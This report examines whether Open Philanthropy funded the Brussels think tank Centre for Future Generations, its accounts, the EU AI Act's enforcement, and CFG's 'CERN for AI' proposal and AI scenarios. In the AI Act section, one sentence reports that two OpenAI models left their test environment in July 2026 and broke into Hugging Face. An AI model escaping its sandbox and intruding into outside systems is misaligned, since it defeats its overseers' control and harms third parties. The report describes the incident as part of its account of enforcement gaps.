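# Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Future Generations: the funding record and EU work on frontier AI, 2023–2025

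## The funder, the think tank and the EU's AI law

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is a Brussels think tank that advises European Union policymakers on advanced AI and three other technologies. Open Philanthropy, a US philanthropic funder renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded work on AI risks since 2015. It is unclear whether it funded CFG between 2023 and 2025. Searches under the think tank's present and former names turned up no such grant, and none appears among 50 entries from Open Philanthropy's public grants database or 20 from the grant list of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. These checks did not cover the rest of the database, so a grant remains possible.

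### Open Philanthropy and its grants

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a US organisation that recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025, it announced that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving and reported that the couple had given over $4 billion through the partnership (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Other donors had contributed more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice that in 2025 up to the announcement. To attract more of these donors, it also turned its programme areas into funds that any large donor can pay into. Coefficient Giving later reported that it had directed over $5 billion since 2014, including more than $1 billion in 2025.

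The funder chooses its causes by how many people or animals a problem affects, how little money the problem already attracts, and how much difference more money could make. Its case for funding AI policy rests mostly on incentives. A company that builds a more capable model is rewarded at once, while the risks are uncertain and distant, and fall largely on other people. Coefficient Giving therefore expects competing companies to spend too little on safety, and considers safety and governance well suited to philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's older post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists training and advice for governments among the work it funds, with the Washington think tanks CSET and the Wilson Center as examples. CFG does similar work in Brussels, which makes it a plausible grantee but does not show that it received a grant.

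Open Philanthropy "recommends" grants in the literal sense. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a staff member investigates a possible grantee, typically for one to three months, and senior staff then decide whether to give conditional approval. The company that employs most of the staff generally does not pay out the money. It sends a formal recommendation to its own grantmaking affiliate or to an outside partner, such as Good Ventures, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust, which carries out legal checks and makes the final decision. Over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have received funding.

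Under this arrangement, a think tank's accounts may name Good Ventures or a community foundation as the payer of a grant, without mentioning Open Philanthropy. The partners can also pay foreign charities and support projects that involve lobbying, so neither CFG's Dutch registration nor its advocacy would have ruled out a grant.

Grants also differ in how much freedom they give the recipient. An organisation may spend general support on any of its work. In August 2024, for example, Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support* provided £4 million (about $5.1 million) over three years to an organisation whose name is easy to confuse with CFG's. Project support pays for particular work. Good Ventures' *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change — AI Governance Initiatives* provided one team with $636,000 over two years for papers, roundtables and policy briefings.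 The difference would matter for CFG. Open Philanthropy also funds biosecurity, on which CFG has a programme, so a project grant to CFG might have had nothing to do with AI. General support could have helped CFG's AI team even if the grant's title didn't mention AI.

Each entry in Open Philanthropy's grants database gives a title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. One entry concerns EU policy. It lists $461,069 to Training for Good for operating costs and an EU Tech Policy Fellowship, under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Good Ventures lists the same grant under January 2025, so money from this funder did reach EU technology policy in the period. The two lists do not always agree, so checking one is no substitute for checking the other. A grant to Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian advocacy group, is $580,236 in Open Philanthropy's database but $523,800 in Good Ventures'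 list, possibly because Good Ventures was not the only payer.

Even the full database would not settle the matter completely. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, it covers "the vast majority" of the funder's grants. The funder leaves out rare cases in which publicity could endanger a grantee or make its work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. New entries usually take a few months to appear, and some wait until the grantee has announced the grant. From 2012 until mid-2025, however, the funder also published a separate page for most grants, with a short summary of the recipient's work. A grant to CFG in 2023 or 2024 would probably have had such a page, and a search for CFG's name would have had a fair chance of finding it. The failure to find one is therefore some evidence against such a grant, though much weaker than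 finding no grant in the full database would be.

### The Centre for Future Generations

Steven Schuurman, a Dutch technology entrepreneur and philanthropist, and Laurens de Groot launched the organisation in March 2021 as the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG). Both still sit on its board. It began operating in March 2022, when it recruited its first team members and opened an office in Rotterdam. It opened its Brussels headquarters in September 2023. These dates come from ICFG's *Our Governance Plan 2021-2025* (2023).

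CFG consists of two legal bodies. The older is a Dutch foundation with ANBI (public-benefit) status, which lets donors deduct their gifts from tax and requires the foundation to publish a yearly financial statement. The other is a Belgian non-profit association that dates from May 2023 and had the Dutch foundation on its board.

The organisation became the Centre for Future Generations at some point after September 2023. The Dutch and Belgian registration numbers in the 2023 plan match those in the Centre's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), so these are the same two bodies under a new name. Anyone looking for a grant from the earlier part of the period has to try both names.

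In 2023 ICFG listed five technologies: advanced AI, neurotechnology, biotechnology, climate engineering and quantum technologies. It ran foresight (the study of possible futures) and governance as separate programmes across all five. By the end of 2025 CFG had dropped quantum technologies from its list and merged foresight and governance into the four remaining programmes. It had also set up an Incubator for short projects, the first of them on how Europe can meet the energy demand of AI data centres without missing its climate goals. Thomas Lingard, previously global head of sustainability at Unilever, became chief executive in March 2025 and led much of this reorganisation. CFG reported the equivalent of 35 full-time staff for that year.

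The advanced AI programme at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) now concentrates on autonomy. CFG says the programme aims to help policymakers judge how much AI systems should decide for themselves, and where people should keep the decision. Its work also includes a proposal for a "CERN for AI", a large public research institution. Besides doing research, CFG briefs officials, answers public consultations and advocates for its own proposals. It has an entry in the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that try to influence EU policy.

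In its 2023 plan, the organisation said its activities "must always aim for a real-world, observable change in policies", which it defined as the adoption of a new policy or the modification of an existing one. It also allowed them to aim for significant changes in how important institutions work. By that standard, a report, a well-attended conference or a mention in the press is at best a step towards such a change.

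### The AI Act

The EU law that matters most for CFG's AI work is the AI Act, which the European Commission describes on its *AI Act* page as "the first-ever legal framework on AI". The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states reached a political deal on it in December 2023. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with most of its duties to follow in stages.

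Much of the Act concerns particular uses of AI. It prohibits a few practices and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment. A separate part covers general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. The companies that provide these models must keep technical documentation, give information about the models to businesses that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the material they used for training. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

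The Act places extra duties on providers of models that pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Of all the Act's rules, these come closest to regulating frontier AI specifically, meaning the most capable models at a given time.

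The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities deal with most high-risk systems. The duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a provider to correct a breach, and impose fines. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, for the technology news site The Next Web, that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market.

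The office has begun to use these powers, sending model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, December 2026). Its ability to go beyond paperwork is less certain. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). In July 2026, two OpenAI models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the intrusion from a company blog post.

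An amending law, the AI Omnibus, delayed other parts of the timetable. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. The duties to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to label deepfakes started on schedule in August 2026. Many national governments are behind on their share of the work. 高 notes that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would act as their single contact point.

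CFG opened its Brussels headquarters about three months before the political deal of December 2023, so it can have had only limited influence on the text. By September 2023 the member states and the Parliament had each adopted a negotiating position, the Parliament's position already included rules for the models behind products like ChatGPT, and the final talks were under way. A young organisation arriving at that stage could hope to affect details at most, though some earlier influence is conceivable because ICFG had staff in Rotterdam from March 2022. CFG had much more opportunity to influence policy afterwards, when the Commission had to work out what the duties on general-purpose models meant in practice, when the Omnibus reopened parts of the law, and when enforcement, which CFG now tracks, began. It could also seek to influence questions that the Act leaves aside, such as whether Europe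 should build advanced AI of its own.

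## What the public record shows about CFG's funding

A wider check of 197 entries in Open Philanthropy's grants database and 50 in Good Ventures' separate list also found no Open Philanthropy grant to CFG. Web searches under CFG's present and former names found no grant page either. CFG's own disclosures name several other donors but leave too much money unattributed to establish whether Open Philanthropy also contributed.

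### The grant lists

Of the 197 entries, 175 come from seven full pages of Open Philanthropy's published general list of grants. Those pages span about October 2023 to early 2025 and include about a third of the grants from that period. The other 22 come from a list of its recent AI grants, and the Good Ventures entries date from April to June 2025. Extracts from ten more list pages, the earliest from February 2023, contain no grant to CFG. The check therefore missed most of the first nine months of 2023, all of the second half of 2025, and many grants in between.

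Searching Good Ventures' *Grants Database* would give a firmer answer with little work. The database held 2,289 grants in mid-2025 and offers all of them as a single download. The search would need to cover CFG's old and new names and different spellings. CFG's *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025) gives the current statutory name with the American spelling "Center", while CFG's *Financial information* page has "Centre". The abbreviation ICFG and the Dutch prefix "Stichting" (foundation) are also worth trying.

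A looser search brings up the wrong organisations. The one most likely to cause confusion is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which received the £4 million grant in August 2024. Open Philanthropy also promised to match that think tank's other fundraising, up to a further £3 million. The grant's own page, *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, lists both biosecurity and AI as focus areas, but its entry in Open Philanthropy's general list gives only biosecurity, so someone who filtered that list for AI would miss it. They could miss a grant to CFG in the same way, because CFG also works on both subjects.

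The known grantee most similar to CFG is probably the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank that promotes international cooperation on frontier AI. Good Ventures lists a two-year general support grant to the institute of $1,461,194. Spread evenly over two years, a grant of that size to CFG would have equaled a little under a fifth of its 2024 income each year.

Open Philanthropy could have made such a grant without listing it, but publication is the default. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for grantees tells them to expect basic information about every grant to go online. An earlier version of the policy, Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, gave more detail on the exceptions. They included work on contentious political issues, where publicity might help a grantee's opponents prepare, and cases in which the grantee asked for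 privacy. The political exception might cover CFG, which lobbies for its proposals, but the funder has been open about paying for other advocacy aimed at the EU. Open Philanthropy listed $300,000 for the Pandemic Action Network under the title "European Commission Aid Advocacy", and Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $460,621 for Eurogroup for Animals to work on EU trade strategy. The grant for Training for Good's EU Tech Policy Fellowship is also easy to find. It is hard to see why CFG would have needed more secrecy than these groups.

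Money could reach CFG without its name appearing in either list. Since 2023 Open Philanthropy has left most individual recipients' names off its grant pages, which would hide a grant to someone on CFG's staff. It also funds organisations that pass money on. In December 2023, for example, it listed $5,026,513 for Effective Altruism Funds, partly for "regranting". There is no sign that CFG benefited in either way, but searching the lists for its name cannot rule it out.

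### The donors CFG names

CFG names three core donors. According to its *Funding principles*, seed funding from the Dreamery Foundation and the Tanka Foundation covers its baseline costs for the first five years, and the Powoki Foundation gives general operating support. CFG describes the Dreamery money as part of the philanthropy of Steven Schuurman, its co-founder and board chair, so the think tank has depended heavily on one of its own founders. Dreamery has also backed pro-climate and pro-European political parties in the Netherlands, in Germany and at European level. CFG takes no money from political parties.

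The public record gives a figure only for Dreamery's support. In its 2023 plan, the International Center for Future Generations expected €2 million a year from the foundation for the first five years. Those years include all of 2023 to 2025, whether they began with the launch in 2021 or the start of operations in 2022.

CFG names its general-support donors in plain text, so a general-support grant from Open Philanthropy should appear alongside Powoki's. Its absence is evidence against such a grant, but not conclusive evidence, because the page describes current supporters and CFG could have removed one whose money had run out.

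Project grants are harder to trace because CFG acknowledges programme donors with logos and gives no amounts. One logo in its annual report belongs to the Long Term People + Planet Foundation, but most of the others remain unidentified. A text search of CFG's website for "Open Philanthropy" would miss the funder if its name appeared only in an image.

Other documents identify two more sources of project money, both for CFG's work on climate interventions. Giving Green's *Centre for Future Generations* (2025) announced that the Giving Green Fund, which supports climate organisations, planned a grant for that programme. Planned uses included hiring, events and a 2026 conference in Brussels on research into cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Giving Green did not publish the amount. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds SAFEGEOGOV, a project on how governments might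 control sunlight-reflecting technology. CFG began the project in June 2025 with UK researchers and the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy.

The ARIA funding also reflects a change in CFG's policy. In 2023 CFG said it would not accept corporate donations or apply for government grants. Its current rule excludes only "primary funding" from governments and corporations, and it now seeks grants from research agencies and public institutions. A donor list from 2023 would therefore be a poor guide to its funders in 2025.

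CFG has promised to publish a list of its funders on its website and in its annual report, but it has not promised to publish the amounts. The EU Transparency Register also holds information on funding, and CFG's entry there, number 286697151251-49, may name donors that its website shows only as logos. The checks for this report did not include that entry.

### What the accounts allow

The figures below come from the Dutch foundation's yearly statements, known as ANBI forms. Centre for Future Generations' *Standaardformulier publicatieplicht Fondswervende instellingen* covers 2023 and 2024, and its *Standard form publication requirement Fundraising institutions (ANBI)* covers 2025.

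| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Income | €2,660,000 | €3,730,060 | €5,416,507 |
| Spending | €1,962,502 | €4,796,626 | €7,121,698 |
| Surplus or deficit | +€697,498 | −€1,066,566 | −€1,705,191 |
| Reserve at year end | €3,882,513 | €2,815,947 | €464,976 |

The forms name no donors. Each year's income sits on a single line, for grants from other non-profit organisations.

The totals still put a rough ceiling on what an unnamed donor could have given. Income over the three years was €11.81 million. If Dreamery paid its €2 million each year, a total of €6 million, then about €5.81 million came from everyone else: €0.66 million in 2023, €1.73 million in 2024 and €3.42 million in 2025. That €5.81 million includes the money from Tanka, Powoki and the programme donors, so any other single donor must have given less. This limits the size of any grant from Open Philanthropy but is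 not evidence that it made one.

CFG's 2023 income left the least room for an Open Philanthropy grant, and the figure is also suspiciously round. A few donors giving round sums in euros would produce a total like €2,660,000, but a grant in dollars probably would not. This is weak evidence against an Open Philanthropy grant that year, because the funder sometimes sets grants in the recipient's currency, as it did with the £4 million grant.

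The amount assumed for Dreamery in 2025 may be too low. CFG's policy plan, which its board approved in November 2025, says that CFG would "ultimately like" no single donor to provide a majority of its annual income, and that this may take time. On the original schedule, Dreamery's share would have fallen from 75% in 2023 to 54% in 2024 and 37% in 2025. The plan's wording makes more sense if one donor was still giving over half, which in 2025 would have meant more than €2.7 million. If that donor was Dreamery, and it kept to the schedule in 2023 and 2024, all other donors together gave less than about €5.1 million from 2023 to 2025.

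On the other hand, donors may have paid in more than the income figures show. The foundation's short-term debts rose from €39,938 at the end of 2023 to €2,351,142 a year later. CFG does not explain the increase, but charities often record a grant as a debt when the money arrives before the work is done. If that happened here, the income figures could understate what donors had paid in by as much as €1.03 million, the short-term debts that remained at the end of 2025.

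The ANBI forms also cover only the Dutch foundation. Its largest expense in 2025 was €4,769,341 in "Gifts", compared with €939,563 for lobbying and advocacy. Most of the gifts probably went to CFG's Belgian association, which employs staff in Brussels. According to the policy plan, the Dutch foundation funds this association through donations. A donor could also have paid the association directly, and that money would not appear in the Dutch income figures.

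Direct payments of this kind may explain why CFG's annual report gives higher totals for 2025 than the ANBI form. The report gives €5.58 million in income and €7.28 million in spending, each about €0.16 million more than the form. It lists both legal bodies, and money that the Belgian association raised and spent itself would increase both totals equally. ARIA's funding could account for the difference, since the Dutch form shows no government income. However, CFG does not explain the difference, and these documents do not give comparable combined totals for 2023 and 2024.

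CFG describes its 2025 overspending as a planned use of reserves to grow before new income was certain. But the reserve fell by €2,350,971, which is €645,780 more than that year's deficit, and the form does not account for the difference. The remaining reserve would have paid for about three and a half weeks of spending at the 2025 rate. CFG now plans to stay at its present size while it looks for more donors.

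### The ACX grant and Open Philanthropy's input

In October 2025, CFG won $30,000 from ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, for its *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* scenarios. This is the only grant for CFG's AI work with a known amount. CFG's pitch and final accounts are on its project page on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. CFG wanted to build a quantitative model and a dashboard that would compare the scenarios with real-world indicators such as world GDP and unemployment. It said that other funding sources typically took longer and came with more restrictions.

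After currency conversion and fees, CFG received €25,613, less than half a percent of the Dutch foundation's income for 2025. Nearly all of it, €25,034.62, paid 85% of a foresight analyst's salary costs from January to April 2026. About €597 more went on AI and cloud software, travel and a €21 working lunch with policymakers. CFG covered the €18.39 overspend from its core funds.

The scenarios had come out in June 2025, so this money cannot have paid for the original work. It paid for updates, the modelling and a report on policy options that CFG published in April 2026. CFG most likely paid the staff who wrote the first version from its core funding, although a project donor behind one of the unidentified logos could have contributed.

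The Manifund page also contains the only direct link these searches found between CFG and Open Philanthropy. CFG wrote there that experts from Open Philanthropy, the think tank RAND, the research group Epoch AI and other organisations had given input on the scenarios. It did not name the experts or say what they contributed. Open Philanthropy also funded RAND and Epoch AI, listing $10.5 million for RAND in about October 2023 and $4,132,488 for Epoch AI in 2025. CFG was evidently consulting people in a field that Open Philanthropy funded, and at least one person at Open Philanthropy knew CFG's work well enough to comment on it. However, experts often comment on outside projects that their employers don't fund, and CFG mentioned Open Philanthropy only as a source of advice.

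## CFG's proposal for a European "CERN for AI"

CFG wants the EU to help build frontier AI as well as regulate it. It published two reports, in September 2024 and January 2025, proposing a large public laboratory for trustworthy AI. The proposal is called "CERN for AI" after the particle physics centre near Geneva. The EU has since started several programmes that resemble parts of the plan, but none is clearly the laboratory CFG described, and the idea was on the Commission's agenda before either report came out.

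### The case for a public laboratory

*CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, begins its case with computing power. It reports that the EU's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 specialised AI chips, most of them from an older generation. Microsoft alone was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024. The Commission planned to invest €800 million in AI infrastructure over three years, while Microsoft was spending $19 billion on data centres every quarter. The best European model then ranked 11th on a leaderboard where users compare AI models.

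Private investment could also provide more computing power, so CFG needs a separate argument for a public institution. It points out that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Companies tend to copy each other's methods and avoid research that may not pay off, which leaves promising approaches to safety unexplored. Regulation cannot solve this problem, because criminals can use a model against European targets even if its developer stays out of the EU market. CFG also worries about dependence on foreign suppliers, since Apple and Meta had already withheld some AI products from the EU.

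These arguments support two goals, catching up with American companies and doing the safety research those companies neglect. CFG connects them by arguing that safety research needs a lot of computing power and that businesses will adopt AI faster if they trust it. The evidence for the second claim is thin. CFG cites a Deloitte finding that organisations that trust AI are 26% more likely to adopt it, but this does not show that these organisations would choose a European public model over an American one.

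### The design

In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a plan for an institution. Its mission would be to "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and to speed up useful applications. At least a quarter of its spending on computing and staff would go to foundational research, such as working out what happens inside a model. The rest could pay for training large models, building applications and designing hardware.

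The research structure borrows from ARPA, the US defence research agency. A programme director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it before independent experts. If the plan won approval, the director would have five to seven years and wide freedom to pursue it, usually through universities and companies across Europe. Sensitive work, and work that needs a permanent team, would take place in-house at a central site. CFG suggests that the laboratory could succeed even if only 10% of its programmes met their goals.

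Security would have two tiers, based on a five-level scale from the think tank RAND. The lower tier would cover most research and protect only against amateurs and opportunistic professionals. The upper tier would cover dangerous models and work such as cyberdefence, with safeguards against criminal groups, insiders and most routine operations by the most capable state hackers. The laboratory would publish its early models openly. It would license later, more dangerous models to vetted companies and run the riskiest ones only on its own servers.

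Member countries would control the laboratory through a board of political representatives, with votes weighted partly by how much each country paid. The board would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions on scaling and release, but stay out of daily management. Two independent expert boards would advise it, and companies could also advise but not vote.

CFG proposes the UK, Switzerland and Canada as founding members alongside the EU countries and their partners in the European Economic Area. Other countries could later become partial members, with access only to less sensitive work.

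CFG favours setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, an EU body for research partnerships between public and private organisations. Such a body can take private money, sell products and set its own pay. It can also start quickly. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But EuroHPC has struggled to hire and had only 36 staff in 2023, while CFG's laboratory would need about 3,000.

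Juijn and colleagues put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, with a central estimate of €31.5 billion:

| Item | Cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---:|---|
| AI chips | €13 billion | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" at €65,000 each |
| Buildings and cooling | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | Markups of 28% within racks and 15% between them |
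| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, 80% utilisation |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and governance |

The total fits the stated assumptions, but the figures for energy and connections do not. The assumptions give about €0.9 billion for energy and €5.6 billion for connections, and the two differences cancel out. The laboratory would cost €10.5 billion a year, about three-quarters as much as Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme.

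In its first report, CFG called it unrealistic simply to reallocate that much of the EU budget, and considered joint borrowing or a pool of public and private money instead. Under the blueprint, most of the initial funding would come from the EU, national governments and companies. Income from licence fees and from renting out spare computing power would come later.

### Objections

Martens, of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, said it made no sense for governments to enter an AI spending race because the chips need replacing after about a year and a half (Allwork.Space, 2025). He was discussing the EU's plans for large AI data centres, but the point applies equally to CFG's proposal.

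CFG replies that a small investment is the riskier choice, because most users will pick the best models and ignore the rest. If the research failed, the laboratory could rent out its chips. In *EU needs a CERN moment*, Pataki and Reddel add that without large improvements in AI, Europe could miss another technology boom.

The rental plan works only if the chips keep their value. CFG assumes they last four years on average. If Martens is right, the laboratory would have to replace its €13 billion of chips within the three years the budget covers. CFG's later *Frontier AI initiative* puts the growth in the cost of developing a frontier model at 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a budget large enough to compete in 2026 would fall far short by 2028.

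CFG has also used the Chinese company DeepSeek to support both sides of this argument. In the blueprint, CFG cites DeepSeek's success as evidence that the richest developer need not win. In its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, it stressed that DeepSeek had still needed billion-dollar infrastructure.

Another complaint is that the new institution would duplicate EuroHPC. In Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025), one commentator urged the EU to make the most of EuroHPC instead of "reinventing the wheel". CFG has a good reply, which is that the existing facilities are too small. The EU's "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers, could each spend at most €400 million on computing, enough for about 5,000 superchips, while OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000. But this supports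 expanding EuroHPC as much as creating a new institution. The case for a new institution rests more on CFG's other point, that the factories have no research strategy of their own and no governance suited to dangerous models.

CFG argues that a focus on general-purpose AI would not be too narrow, because such models are overtaking specialised ones at many tasks and the laboratory would try several approaches at once. These could include systems with mathematical guarantees on their behaviour and systems that combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. The laboratory could also build specialised models where they promised large benefits. This variety spreads the scientific risk but much less of the financial risk, because chips, connections and buildings account for about 78% of the budget, so most of the money would go on one kind of infrastructure whichever approach worked. CFG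 considers that spending safe because it expects any successful method to need large amounts of computing power.

CFG's weakest reply is to the objection that the laboratory could speed up the AI race. It criticises American companies for cutting corners on safety as they compete, and American policymakers for encouraging them because of China. Yet it also warns that this may be the EU's last chance to catch up, and it wants a laboratory that could one day push the limits of the most advanced systems. It argues that a public institution with high standards could start a "race to the top", pressing competitors to become safer and more transparent, but gives no evidence that companies would respond this way. The blueprint calls for safety thresholds and for extra oversight as models become more powerful, but leaves the laboratory to write the detailed rules after it opens.

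Some supporters of a CERN for AI want it to resemble CERN more closely than CFG's design does. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, credit CERN's success partly to its founding treaty, its purely public funding and a governing body with a scientific and a political delegate from each country. CFG's design has none of these features, though it would, like CERN, concentrate people and equipment in one place. CFG rejects a treaty because negotiating one would take too long. CERN has historically focused on fundamental science, as Chatham House notes, while CFG's laboratory would also sell products and keep some research secret.

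### What the EU did next

In February 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Agence Europe's *European Commission announces €200 billion AI investment initiative* reported that €20 billion of this was for "gigafactories", very large AI data centres. Most of the €200 billion was a pledge from an industry group, according to Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* (2026).

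The gigafactories come close to CFG's proposal in scale and share its mix of public and private money, but they provide computing power without a research institution to use it. CFG expects member states and companies to control more than 83% of that computing power.

RAISE, the Commission's research initiative, was a chance to create the institution CFG wanted. CFG urged the Commission to make RAISE an independent body, perhaps a Joint Undertaking, with a central team of researchers and a network of programmes across Europe. The Commission chose only the network, and its *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025) calls RAISE a "virtual institute". CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* gives its funding as €107 million, about one three-hundredth of what CFG wanted for its laboratory. Some of the €107 million may not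 reach projects until 2028 or 2029, according to Science|Business's *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception*.

In *The RAISE trilemma*, CFG criticised the result, saying that RAISE was trying to do too much and should choose between helping academics get computing power, backing risky innovation as ARPA does, and running a frontier laboratory. It welcomed the plan to fund both research on AI itself and the use of AI in science. The blueprint had proposed the same combination, but the idea is too general to show that the Commission took it from CFG.

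The closest match to the blueprint is the Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission launched in November 2025. CFG described it as a planned non-profit, publicly and privately funded and open to partners outside the EU, that would develop more reliable models. These features are close to the blueprint's, but the founders had yet to settle the detailed mission, security, leadership and governance, where the blueprint would be most useful.

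It is unclear whether the planned laboratory has opened. *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that it was due to launch in late March. In July, the OECD policy database entry *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026) described the initiative as an effort "to coordinate research, infrastructure and governance", which sounds more like a network than a laboratory.

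CFG had wanted a single institution large enough to compete with the leading companies, but other projects in 2026 have spread the work further. In February the European Commission opened a competition, announced in *Turning strategy into action* (2026), to fund one project to train a frontier model. Germany put €125 million into a programme to help create frontier laboratories in Europe, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). SPRIND, a German innovation agency that CFG had held up as a model, runs the programme. In June, DW reported that French and German research institutes were about to agree on a joint AI centre with offices in both countries.

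### How much influence did CFG have?

The Centre for Future Generations wrote in its 2025 annual report that the blueprint "helped move the idea to the top of the EU agenda". The dates make it unlikely that the blueprint played a large role. Hoos and Irgens say that European AI scientists have called for a CERN for AI for nearly ten years. CEPS's *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2024) reviewed proposals for large European AI projects. That same month, von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does.

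CFG's first report followed on 4 September, according to SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness*. Later that month, four months before the blueprint appeared, Reddel and Pataki noted in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that members of von der Leyen's new team already had the job of making the idea a reality. In a picture caption in its annual report, CFG acknowledges that it wrote both reports after von der Leyen mentioned the idea.

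CFG could still have helped to keep the idea alive or make it more ambitious. It discussed its first report with EU institutions and national governments before publishing the blueprint. Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament, gave feedback on the blueprint, and one of its authors had previously worked for her. However, InvestAI came only about two weeks after the blueprint, too soon for the blueprint itself to have prompted a plan of that size. CFG's *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* says that InvestAI followed "calls for action from CFG" and others. InvestAI did come after those calls, but this does not show that CFG's calls made a difference.

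RAISE is a better test, because CFG told the Commission what it wanted while the design was still open. The Commission did not adopt the central laboratory, the most important part of CFG's request. The Frontier AI Initiative came closer to the request, but CFG claimed no credit when it welcomed the plan.

Official citations would be stronger evidence of influence. CFG's annual report names no official document that cites either CERN for AI report. The only Commission reference it mentions is to CFG's AI scenarios. The Commission's own papers on the gigafactories, RAISE and the Frontier AI Initiative have not been checked for citations of CFG.

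## AI scenarios, policy options and work on the AI Act

Most of CFG's other AI work covers topics beyond the AI Act. It has published a set of scenarios, a list of policy options tested against them, and a report on artificial general intelligence. On the Act, CFG has published commentary and a database of enforcement actions, but there is little sign that it gave formal input. CFG does not cite any EU policy that changed because of this work.

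### How CFG built its scenarios

In *Advanced AI: Possible futures*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe five ways AI could develop up to 2032, each with two endings. CFG later summarised them in its *AI Preparedness* report of April 2026, on which this table draws:

| Scenario | What happens | Main issue for Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows as good training data runs short, and models spread widely | Using AI well and limiting misuse |
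| Big AI | A few companies dominate | Keeping alternatives to suppliers that could cut off access |
| Arms Race | The US and China compete, and safety comes second | Resisting pressure to join one side |
| Diplomacy | A serious incident or evidence of catastrophic risk brings governments together | Making use of its regulatory and diplomatic experience |
| Takeoff | AI systems automate AI research, so progress compounds | Having the capacity to act in time |

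CFG separates the scenarios mainly by whether progress is fast or gradual, and by whether one actor or several control advanced AI. These two distinctions give only four combinations, so the five scenarios must also differ in other ways. Arms Race and Diplomacy, for instance, differ in whether governments cooperate.

The Centre for Future Generations says it began its AI scenarios by listing 25 factors that could alter major policy or investment decisions, then kept nine that were fairly independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents could make AI research at least three times as fast. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, the team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. It revised these after expert feedback and finished in April 2025.

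CFG relied heavily on judgement when discarding scenarios. It dropped every arms race without automated AI research because it assumed that governments would not otherwise treat AI as a security priority. It also left out futures in which very powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, spread without large-scale misuse. CFG excluded this outcome "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That choice is defensible, but it biases the set against the most powerful open models. Another rule is hard to follow because CFG defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year in one place and at least a year in another.

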